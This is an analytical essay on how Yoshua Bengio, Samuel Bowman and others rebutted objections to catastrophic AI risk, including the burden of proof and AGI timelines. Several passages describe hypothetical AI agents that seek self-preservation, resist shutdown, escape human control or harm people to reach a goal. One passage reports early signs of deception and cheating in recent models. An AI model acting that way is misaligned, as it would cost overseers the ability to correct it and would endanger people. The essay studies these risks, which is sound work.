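# How converted deep learning researchers answered objections to catastrophic AI risk in writing

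## Who changed their minds, and what they wrote

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers train large networks of simple computing units on data. It underlies chatbots, image generators and most of the other AI that people now use. For most of the field's history, few of its researchers thought much about whether their work could end in catastrophe. That began to change around 2021, and changed much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some established researchers said publicly that they had misjudged the danger. A very small number of them then wrote down the objections their colleagues still raised and answered them.

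Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, is the main author of such replies. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, and journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. They now disagree about whether advanced AI could threaten human survival, and the reason can't be that one side doesn't understand neural networks. Bengio and Hinton think it could. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now the head of his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about extinction.

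### The ideas in dispute

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio counted more than extinction as catastrophic. He included outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies and outcomes that severely damage democracy and human rights.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as good as a human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI well beyond human experts at nearly all of them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio left physical work out of the definition and set aside whether a machine has "true" intelligence; both terms describe only performance. In the FAQ a year earlier, he used "superhuman" for AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" for a superhuman system that would seriously threaten humanity if it had harmful goals.

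An agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. A chatbot that drafts an email is not an agent, but the same model becomes one if someone sets it up to send the email, read the reply and decide what to do next. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it requires no malice on anyone's part. In May 2023, Bengio gave the example of an AI told to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle to the goal and nobody had defined harm clearly enough.

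Instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help an agent reach almost any other goal. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that an agent with a goal has to preserve itself to make sure the goal is achieved. Hinton put it more bluntly, saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and Bengio pointed out in the same talk that every such scenario involves agents. He also writes about misuse, which is a separate worry because a terrorist or a dictator could do great harm with an AI that follows orders perfectly.

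### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and spent most of it asking whether a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as a few laws explain much of physics. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he described his earlier views on the dangers of AI. He had thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He had expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. He had also thought it would be difficult to design safeguards for human-level AI, since it would probably look quite different from the methods then in use. He was glad that some people studied AI safety but saw no need to join them, and he had never considered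 whether some code should be kept from the public.

Bengio had read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people might fail to keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He understood the argument about misalignment but went on as before. He expected things to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

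When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking. As far as Bengio could tell, OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had just used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This was awkward for him because he had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked ingredients for that kind of reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might supply them. If scale was closing part of the gap and his own project might close more of it, he had to revise his earlier timeline for AI progress.

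His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, though his accounts differ slightly. In the FAQ, he gave his earlier range as 20 to 100 years and put 95% confidence on the new one, which he applied there to "superhuman" intelligence. Two months later, he gave the earlier range as "decades to centuries" and his confidence in the new one as 90%. These figures are his impressions of his own past opinions rather than measurements.

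An argument Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023 pushed him further. Hinton argued that an AI using only the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass humans, because digital computers can pass what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Human speech carries only about 39 bits a second.

ChatGPT mostly changed Bengio's mind about timing. He learned little from it about whether a powerful AI would be misaligned, since he had encountered Russell's argument for that four years earlier. Colleagues who still hold Bengio's old timetable therefore have the same reason to stay calm that he once had, which is partly why his later replies spend so much space on timing. He did learn about misuse from the new systems. He saw that a few instructions, or a little cheap extra training, could turn an apparently harmless model toward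 malicious ends. He also saw from AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to act on the internet, that making such an agent was easy. He signed an open letter that called for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4, began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

He gave feeling a larger part in his later accounts. When TIME interviewed him in late August 2023, he compared the experience to learning that one had been building a bomb. In his 2025 talk, he said he had known some of the safety arguments from books and conversations but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said he changed course out of love, not fear.

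The latest and harshest account is Bengio's (2026) open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he admitted to motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He had minimized the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, and had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened.

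Bengio's confession calls for some care because he wrote the letter to persuade employees of the leading AI companies to resign, and admitting his own bias could help persuade them. He also told them that organizations like his own need people like them. (In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design.) But he had made a similar admission in August 2023, when he described himself as "somehow looking the other way" and added that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking. If he once believed what suited him, that doesn't prove his new belief is right. Judging the new belief requires looking at his arguments, and he had published many of them by 2026.

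### Four texts in fourteen months

Numbered objections with replies are an old form in writing about AI. Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). One, the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the study of AI's threat to humanity to Turing.

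Bengio came to answering objections in writing gradually. In May 2023 he published a post on how "rogue" AIs might arise, meaning autonomous systems that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity. He wrote it somewhat like a proof, with definitions, hypotheses and claims. He started from the premise that brains are biological machines, concluded that human-level machine intelligence must be possible, and then described two routes to disaster. Someone could build a rogue AI on purpose, or people pursuing ordinary goals, such as market share or an advantage in cyberwar, could build one by accident.

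Bengio published the FAQ in June, this time answering questions from an imagined skeptic who sees no reason to worry. He said he wanted to clarify the arguments mainly for himself, because he would have liked to be convinced that he was wrong. Bengio once held some of the skeptic's views himself. When the skeptic asks whether anybody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, Bengio begins his answer by admitting that he used to think exactly like this.

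He opened the August essay on psychology by correcting a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and said he had never made that statement. The rest of the essay covers the personal history told above and his guess at why experts disagree so strongly.

Nearly a year passed before Bengio published "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously" in July 2024. In the FAQ he had presented himself as someone with about a decade's interest in the social effects of AI and no special expertise in ethics. Since then he had debated skeptics many times, often LeCun, whom he calls a friend, and had published a paper on the international governance of AGI laboratories. He had also become chair of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a survey of the evidence involving more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. He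 now sorted the objections by who holds them, under headings that begin "For those who think". He was also less patient. In 2023 he had hoped that someone would convince him, but in 2024 he wrote that many of the "no worry" arguments he had met were only the intuitions of people who felt certain.

### Bowman, Hinton and the others

Samuel Bowman started earlier and wrote for a narrower audience. He is a professor at New York University who works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he shared a position paper meant as an introduction to AI risk for NLP researchers. He had gathered from discussions at conferences that a large majority of them did not know the arguments or saw no connection to their own work.

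In 2022 Bowman began a long research leave, most of which he has spent at the AI company Anthropic, where he leads a research group on the alignment and evaluation of language models. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) The same year he started the Alignment Research Group at New York University, which he led until 2024, according to Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, and wrote an essay explaining why to fellow language researchers. Unlike Bengio's replies, the essay made a positive case and answered only one objection, the suspicion that the whole subject belongs to effective altruists and other odd people. Bowman wrote it this way because he believed that most of his readers had never heard the warnings properly, whereas Bengio was writing for people who had heard and rejected them.

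"Converted" also fits him more loosely, because he does not say in the essay that he had once dismissed the danger. He wrote that the pace of progress had shocked him, and that he had become aware of some of these ideas through the effective altruism movement, which he came to through charitable giving.

Hinton's conversion looks much like Bengio's, and drew more attention. He had worked at Google since 2013 and left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, Fortune (2023) reported. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, but like Bengio, he came to expect it sooner.

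Hinton then turned to public speaking, including a lecture at Cambridge in 2023. In September 2026 he spoke at a briefing for US senators, and that November he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was also on the program (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He also answers objections aloud, one at a time. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10% to 20% chance of human extinction had no basis in science. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The reply is memorable, but Hinton seems never to have collected his answers in a document that a skeptic could go through line by line.

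Yoshua Bengio seems to be almost the only deep learning researcher who has replied at length in writing to objections he once shared, mainly in his FAQ of 2023 and his text of 2024. *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021), by OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, is the closest parallel. Schulman wrote it as a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, and drew it mostly from his conversations with machine learning researchers outside the safety field, partly so he wouldn't have to work out the same answers again. The Skeptic asks whether alignment will solve itself as models get smarter, whether it differs from ordinary AI research, and whether there is any point in starting now. These questions are more about the value of a research program than about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and Schulman did not present himself as a former skeptic.

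## How the replies are built and where they put the burden of proof

Before answering any objection in the 2023 FAQ, Bengio asked readers to estimate three probabilities. How likely is it that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford? If they do, how likely is it that someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal, or instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned? How likely is it that existing defenses would protect us anyway? He showed readers how to multiply their answers to get a rough overall risk, and at the end he asked them to answer again and see whether their estimates had changed.

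The poll helps to show where people disagree. A researcher who thinks superhuman AI is fifty years off and one who expects it soon but trusts our defenses may both call themselves unworried, for unrelated reasons. Bengio mentioned giving the poll to some AI researchers, but he gave no before-and-after figures, so the FAQ contains no evidence that his answers changed anyone's mind.

His term "superdangerous" also divides the question by separating what a system can do from what it pursues. The skills he had in mind were strategic reasoning, manipulation, inventing new technologies and hacking. He added that an AI doesn't have to beat people at everything to be a threat, so a skeptic can't rebut the argument just by naming something machines do badly.

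The 22 questions come in six groups, which cover whether superhuman AI is coming, how it differs from earlier dangerous technologies, whether alignment is hard, how catastrophic risk compares with other harms, what restrictions would do to openness and democracy, and whether it is too late to act. Alignment is the largest group, with eight questions. Bengio added a 23rd question, about AI's lack of a body, after posting the text.

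Bengio is polite to the imagined skeptic who asks all the questions, and about half of his answers begin by granting something ("Very true", "You are right that"). But the skeptic's views are hard to reconcile. In question 1 the skeptic thinks superhuman AI may take centuries, if it ever comes, and by question 21 he thinks it is too late to stop it.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio dropped both the poll and the single skeptic and put his own case first. He argued that companies are racing toward AGI and ASI while nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend, which he called the problem of alignment and control. Even if someone solved it, he wrote, people would still face the "coordination problem" of stopping a person, company or government from abusing the technology. He noted that perfect coordination would make alignment less pressing, because everyone could agree not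 to run the risky experiments.

The objections then follow under 13 headings, sorted by who holds them. This removes the contradictions, since nobody has to hold all 13 views. The 2024 arrangement also requires the skeptic to refute a case that has already been made. In 2023 the skeptic more or less set the agenda, though Bengio had summarized his own main points beforehand.

### Which objections stayed

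| Objection | Bengio, FAQ, 2023 | Bengio, essay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible or far away | Questions 1 and 2 | Two headings |
| Nobody can write rules for something that doesn't exist yet | Question 3 | Under the heading on "many decades" |
| AI may match people but won't surpass them | No question; touched on in answers | Own heading |
| Humanity has survived other dangerous technologies | Question 4 | Gone |
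| Nobody sane would tell an AI to destroy humanity | Question 5 | No heading; Bengio assumes a few people would |
| AI will share our values, or will have no drive to survive or dominate | Questions 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13 | One heading, on AI that will be "kind to us" |
| We can keep AI off the network (an "air gap") | Question 11 | Gone |
| Nobody will build AI that is unsafe | Question 14 | Heading on corporations and existing laws |
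| We can unplug it | Question 15 | No heading; resistance to shutdown appears in other answers |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Question 16 | Own heading |
| The risk is too uncertain to count | Question 17 | Two headings: Pascal's wager and the lack of reliable numbers |
| Fear of extinction could produce a surveillance state | Question 18 | Gone |
| Openness is good, and good AIs can beat bad ones | Questions 6, 7, 19 and 20 | One heading, on open source |
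| It is too late, regulation will fail, and we should speed up | Question 21 | Three headings: acceleration, treaties, the genie out of the bottle |
| It is all hype | Question 22 | Gone |
| AI has no body | Question 23 | A short passage on robotics |
| China will get ahead if the West slows down | No question | Own heading |

Bengio's 2024 reply focuses more on politics and less on machines than his earlier one. It has one heading for what had been five separate questions about an AI's values and drives, while seven of its 13 headings are about companies, governments and public debate. Bengio had spent much of the year between the two on international governance, which probably explains a lot of the change.

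Bengio didn't say why he dropped any of the objections, but the reasons can't all be the same. Few people were still seriously proposing air gaps, and he had already written in 2023 that with ChatGPT "the ship has sailed". Unplugging lost its heading, but he still argued in 2024 that an AI with a goal of self-preservation would resist being turned off. On hype, he now turns the accusation of self-interest around, saying that many calls to speed up come from very rich people and lobbies with money at stake.

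The most important omission is the objection about a surveillance state. In 2024 Bengio wrote favorably about computer chips that would run only code approved by an agreed authority. Readers who had feared in 2023 that governments would use extinction risk as an excuse to watch everyone therefore had more reason to ask about it, but the objection no longer had its own heading.

Some of the new headings in 2024 developed from questions in 2023. When the 2023 skeptic says people won't build unsafe AI, Bengio answers that people can be greedy, malicious or wrong. In 2024 he adds, more specifically, that a company can profit from a risk whose harm falls on everyone else, as drug makers did with thalidomide. The heading on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should decide what we do, grew out of question 17. The US-China rivalry had no question of its own in 2023.

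Bowman took a different approach in 2022. His headings are steps in an argument that progress is fast and unplanned, that the field could match human ability on many important cognitive tasks, and that the consequences could be very strange and very bad. He reduced the danger to two conditions, that systems are competent enough and that people can't reliably audit their reasoning. He gave most objections only a clause, setting aside as beside the point whether language models really understand anything, whether they would be like people in some deep sense, and whether they could match us at robotics. That is enough for a language researcher who has never heard the case, but someone with a worked-out objection gets much less from Bowman than from Bengio.

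### Objections without owners

Bengio attributed none of these objections to a named skeptic. Most of the researchers he named in the FAQ's answers are on his side, among them Hinton and Russell. One question, "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", is in quotation marks, so presumably somebody said it. In 2024 he mentioned LeCun once, in the introduction, and did not connect him to any of the 13 positions.

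The FAQ's acknowledgements give some idea of who checked the paraphrases. Bengio thanked 22 people for comments on the draft, including Russell, Dan Hendrycks and Andrew Critch, who were all publicly worried about catastrophe already. He also had at least one critical reader in Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact and has argued in public that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. But her objection is to the field's priorities, which is different from thinking that catastrophe is close to impossible. LeCun, the obvious person to ask about that view, is not on the list.

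Leaving out names was a courtesy that let Bengio disagree with friends without embarrassing them, and let readers drop an opinion they recognized as theirs without having lost a public argument. But a writer can be courteous and still let readers check. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a defense of taking unlikely disasters seriously, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) targeted an unsigned editorial in *Nature*, partly to criticize an institution instead of individuals. He quoted the editorial, so readers can check whether he quoted it fairly.

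A study that kept the names shows more clearly what Bengio's readers lose without them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two human coders checked a sample covering thirty speakers. In one line of argument, LeCun claims that an AI trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He adds that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

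The closest argument that Bengio's 2024 essay addresses is a weaker one, that if everyone had an AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. Bengio replies that an attacker may have the advantage, for instance by releasing a pathogen before anyone has a cure, and this does count against the spam filter comparison. He doesn't take up LeCun's point about how fast breakthroughs spread, though his own fear that one laboratory could suddenly pull far ahead depends on LeCun being wrong about this. LeCun could fairly say that nobody had answered him, though Bengio never claimed to be doing so.

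Attributing an argument to a named skeptic wouldn't remove all the guesswork. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker had left unstated, so anyone who writes out a skeptic's argument has to supply some of the premises. A named skeptic can at least object to the ones that were added.

Bengio also had few scholarly papers to quote. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that skeptics had mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They too declined to attribute their reconstructed arguments to anyone, but they first described what particular critics had said and then wrote out the premises and conclusion, so a reader can see how far the reconstruction differs from what the critics said. Skeptics have the same trouble. In *Unfalsifiable stories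 of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to respond to, and they settled on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the nearest substitute.

A reply doesn't always need to name the people it answers, if their claim is specific enough. Bowman wrote that serious researchers, whom he didn't name, still believed language models could not handle negation, and that ten minutes of trying OpenAI's models should be enough to refute them. Anyone could run that test, but few of the objections in Bengio's lists are so easy to check. Anonymity isn't even courteous in his remark about rich accelerationists, because it casts suspicion on a group of people none of whom can answer for themselves.

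### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof is a rule about who must supply evidence, and how much, before others accept a claim or adopt a policy. Bengio states his near the start of the 2024 essay. He says there is a compelling basic case that the race to AGI could be dangerous, and the stakes are very high, so we should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He thinks most "no worry" arguments fall far short of that standard.

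Bengio's 2024 essay relies more on a rule about the burden of proof than on any single fact about AI. The rule requires near certainty from skeptics but only a plausible possibility from Bengio. On timing, he asks who could honestly say that big advances are *certainly* not around the corner. On whether ASI would be kind, he says that without a clear case for kindness we have to prepare for the plausible bad outcomes. He says he would understand a request to keep quiet about catastrophe if it came with a strong argument that catastrophe is impossible. He had recommended "agnostic prudence" in 2023, but only as a remark within one answer, whereas the 2024 essay applies the rule in all 13 answers.

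Others have placed the burden of proof slightly differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that developers must show their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it runs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument from the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". On this view, the alarm of many leading AI experts meets that threshold.

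Price gives the fullest defense of Bengio's kind of rule. The worse a possible failure is, he argues, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out to be fine because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both places the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse, and Price thinks that anyone who finds this unfair to AI skeptics has misunderstood risk management.

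The hospital comparison is a good one, but emergency rooms can accept false alarms because a blood test is cheap. The same reasoning wouldn't justify open-heart surgery for every patient with chest pain. So the rule strongly supports paying attention, funding research and testing systems. It gives much weaker support to treaties, restrictions on open weights or slower development, which could do serious harm if the alarm is false. Bengio moves rather quickly from the first group of measures to the second. He does say that every decision needs its pros and cons weighed, but a proposed restriction also needs evidence about its downsides.

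Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known critics of catastrophe-based regulation, start with the restrictions it would impose. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they count an intervention as more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure would do, or if it falls on companies whose tools other people might misuse. An earlier version of their rule was that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Writers at Lawfare, a site about law and national security, replied that this would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. That seems right. Requiring every reasonable person to agree before restricting anything is as lopsided as allowing any restriction until someone proves AI safe.

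### "Vague and unfalsifiable"

Daniel Lemire, a specialist in software performance, raises a more basic objection than who bears the burden of proof. In *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), he calls the claim that AI much like ChatGPT might soon kill us all "vague and unfalsifiable". He grants that people with credentials, such as Bengio, believe it, and he reminds readers of the Year-2000 bug.

Lemire names Bengio but doesn't describe his view quite fairly, so naming an opponent doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bengio wrote in the FAQ that ChatGPT was not yet dangerous, because it isn't smarter than we are. He worries about later systems with goals of their own.

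But the charge of unfalsifiability has some force. A claim that something *might* happen isn't disproved by the fact that it hasn't happened yet. Extinction by ASI also can't be tested for in the way the Year 2000 bug could. That fault was specific (software stored years as two digits), the date was known, and engineers could set a clock forward and watch what broke.

Readers can still test parts of the argument, and the 2023 text makes this easier than the 2024 one. The poll's statement about superhuman AI has a ten-year limit, so it can turn out false in 2033. In the 2024 essay, Bengio recommends humility about timing and gives no date to check. Other parts concern how AI systems behave, and the case for worry would be weaker if capable systems never deceived anyone or noticed when people were testing them. In 2026 Bengio told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that some concerns had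 been "only theoretical until this year", and that some leading models now showed early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. This evidence doesn't demonstrate that AI will cause extinction, but it supports the case for worry when it could have weakened it.

Lemire's complaint about vagueness applies at least as well to the burden-of-proof rule, because Bengio's essay gives no figure for how strong "very strong evidence" must be. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk taken from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a far larger number. It argues that precautions are easily justified by a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Bengio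 came close to that figure when he told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong "is not acceptable to me". A skeptic might conceivably argue that the risk is below 1%, but nobody could show that it is below one in 10 million for a machine that doesn't exist, so a skeptic held to that standard can't win.

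One objection to the rule is that it would justify worry about any technology. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a version of this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, pointing out that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasion. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives real examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, when chemical weapons were the great fear, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international politics, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Both warnings had enormous stakes, a believable mechanism and a distinguished person behind them.

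Mueller's examples weaken Bengio's argument less than they might, because the men he cites claimed to know what would happen, while Bengio claims only what could happen. It would also be odd to conclude from them that nobody should have taken precautions against nuclear war. But the examples do show how often plausible predictions by eminent people turn out wrong, which is a reason not to judge whether the basic case is compelling by how many experts are worried.

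Bengio's best answer is that his rule requires a plausible route to disaster as well as high stakes, and he can describe such a route for AI. In the FAQ, he wrote that a technology's danger depends on how powerful it is, how much it acts on its own, and how many people can get hold of it. Nuclear weapons are powerful, but very few people can get one. Software is easy to copy, and a superhuman AI might also build smarter versions of itself, which no earlier technology could do. Most inventions clearly fail this test. The alien invasion fails it too, because nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring the aliens here. Engineered viruses pass it, and people do regulate dangerous pathogens, so the rule doesn't single out AI.

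He also distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to work on the details. He allowed that a skeptic could win the argument, at least in principle, by producing a method that demonstrably controls advanced AI and would still work for ASI.

This is a good answer to Lemire and to the charge that the rule would justify fear of anything. It also makes the argument depend almost entirely on there being a "compelling basic case", which the skeptics dispute. LeCun could accept Bengio's rule and remain unworried, because he thinks the route to disaster is missing a step.

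## Replies to the claim that human-level AI is impossible or far away

Bengio's disaster scenario starts with AGI, which nobody has built. If AGI is impossible, or at least a century away, there is little point in arguing about what goals it would have. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), a position paper for language researchers, quotes a well-known version of this view from the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation on mars".

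A more careful skeptic can argue that a language model, trained to predict the next word of a text, only learns which words tend to follow which. On this view, it gets better at imitating people who understand things without coming to understand them itself. The imagined skeptic in Bengio's FAQ adds that current systems lack fundamental pieces, and that finding them could take centuries because nobody really understands intelligence. The FAQ also compares research to climbing a mountain and then seeing another that the first had hidden. Some of the obstacles that remained in 2023 were already known, such as getting a machine to break a long task into smaller ones or to reason slowly and deliberately.

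Other skeptics accept that AGI may come but think nothing useful can be done about it yet. They argue that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, so writing rules for superhuman AI before anyone has seen it is a waste of time.

### Judging a machine by what it can do

In 2024, Bengio answered the objection that AI systems only predict the next word by arguing that their danger depends on which problems they can solve. He agrees that they lack "true" intelligence if that means human-like intelligence, but calls this a distraction in a discussion of risk. In his view, a machine that can plan better than we can is equally dangerous however it does its planning. He also sets aside the question of consciousness, because nobody understands it well and it isn't clear that AGI would need it.

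Bowman had made a similar point three years earlier about an influential paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this, provided that "meaning" refers to the connection between words and a world outside language. But he pointed out that one cannot infer from this how well the system will do at a task that involves only words. By that definition, a program could translate well between two languages without having access to meaning. Other researchers had nonetheless cited the paper as though it showed that language models must perform badly.

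This reply answers the objection as a point about definitions. A skeptic can still turn the objection into a prediction by saying that a machine without real understanding will fail at some particular task. The prediction is a better objection because events can prove it wrong, as they did with the claim that language models can't handle negation. LeCun's current case against language models is a prediction of this kind.

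### From biological machines to copied researchers

Bengio argued in the FAQ that AGI is possible because scientists agree that the brain is a biological machine, and there is no evidence that people couldn't build another machine at least as intelligent. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't address how far away AGI is. Nobody can build a whole liver from scratch, for example, even though the liver is also a biological machine.

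He also sees no scientific reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. Computers already beat us at many specialized tasks. They can also share what they learn, which was the argument of Hinton's that had moved Bengio in 2023. Computers can each study a different part of the data and then exchange trillions of parameters, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Together they can read nearly the whole internet, which no person could do in a lifetime.

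Copying matters even more to the 2024 argument. Training a large model is slow and expensive, but its owner can then run many copies at once, which is how GPT-4 could serve millions of people. Bengio imagines a company training a model as good as the best human AI researchers. The company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. They could build a model that was even better at AI research, and repeating this process might take AI from AGI to ASI within months. On this account, matching people at AI research would be enough to make AI dangerous, even if it were still worse than people at other tasks. Robotics still lags well behind, but AI systems with the skills of robotics researchers could speed it up.

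This is probably the most important step in the reply and also one of the least certain. A hundred thousand copies of one researcher presumably have the same blind spots, and they would all need computers to run their experiments. Bengio doesn't discuss either problem in his reply. But even if the copies together did only the work of a few thousand good people, they would still amount to an enormous research laboratory.

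### How soon, and what to do in the meantime

Bengio's 95% interval of 5 to 20 years, given in June 2023, runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043. It leaves only a 5% chance for any time outside it, yet in the same answer he told the skeptic that, with luck, the work might take "many more decades". The interval is a much stronger claim than he needs, because his case for acting now requires only that nobody can rule out a short timeline.

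He defends the weaker claim fairly well. When the skeptic lists open problems, he replies "Very true" and adds that his concern doesn't depend on bigger models being enough. There may be a major unseen obstacle, or there may not. Investors are spending billions of dollars, and researchers are working on every problem the skeptic lists. He asks, "What if they pan out in the next few years?"

ChatGPT surprised him and, he says, most other AI researchers. That is a good reason for humility about forecasts, including the new ones. People who were wrong by decades in one direction haven't shown that they can now name the right 15-year window. In the 2024 essay he gave no interval, and allowed that progress might stall and AGI might take decades.

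In 2024 Bengio sketched the missing breakthrough, suggesting that AGI might need little more than GPT-4's knowledge combined with AlphaGo's planning. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could plan better than people, but its programmers had given it the rules of the game. GPT-4 had learned broad knowledge and fluent language from its training data but planned poorly. Bengio added that many people also reason badly, contradict themselves and make things up, so human-level AI may be closer than it looks.

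This recipe is hard to apply outside games because it relies on known rules. AlphaGo could plan because it knew exactly how each move would change the board, and the rules settled who had won. Elsewhere, a machine has to learn what its actions will do, and often nobody can say for certain whether it has succeeded.

Finally, Bengio argued that laws, regulators and treaties take years and sometimes decades to set up, so a government that waits until it sees AGI will start too late. He wrote in the FAQ that a technology with more than 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers' stage. His working guess was that a superhuman AI would be a large neural network of the current kind with extra machinery for deliberate reasoning. Whatever the design, governments can license developers, audit them, and require them to test what their systems can do and report the results.

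Some of Bengio's precedents are stronger than others. The 1910s proposals he mentions for controlling atomic power were only proposals, and they didn't prevent the bomb. International rules on biological agents are a better example because they apply whatever the pathogen, though their drafters already knew what an epidemic was. Bengio admits that the problem is real and refers to the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. His answer to the Wright brothers comparison is therefore stronger for systems much like the ones people already use than for ASI, which nobody has seen.

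### Failures of yesterday's models

Bowman's paper is about the evidence that human-level AI is far away. He argued that researchers in his field had grown so wary of hype that they often understated what the best systems could do, which he called underclaiming. One cause was that readers took published studies of old models to apply to new ones.

Bowman's clearest example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. He took a random sample of ten papers analyzing language models from a major 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model so similar in design that researchers could generally have reused their methods unchanged, scored 96%. Anyone who surveyed the literature would therefore have compared the successes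 of the latest systems with the failures of systems about three years older, and might have doubted the successes.

He found another source of error in tests that people build by searching for questions a particular model gets wrong. If the test keeps only those questions, that model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but its score doesn't measure the model's overall ability.

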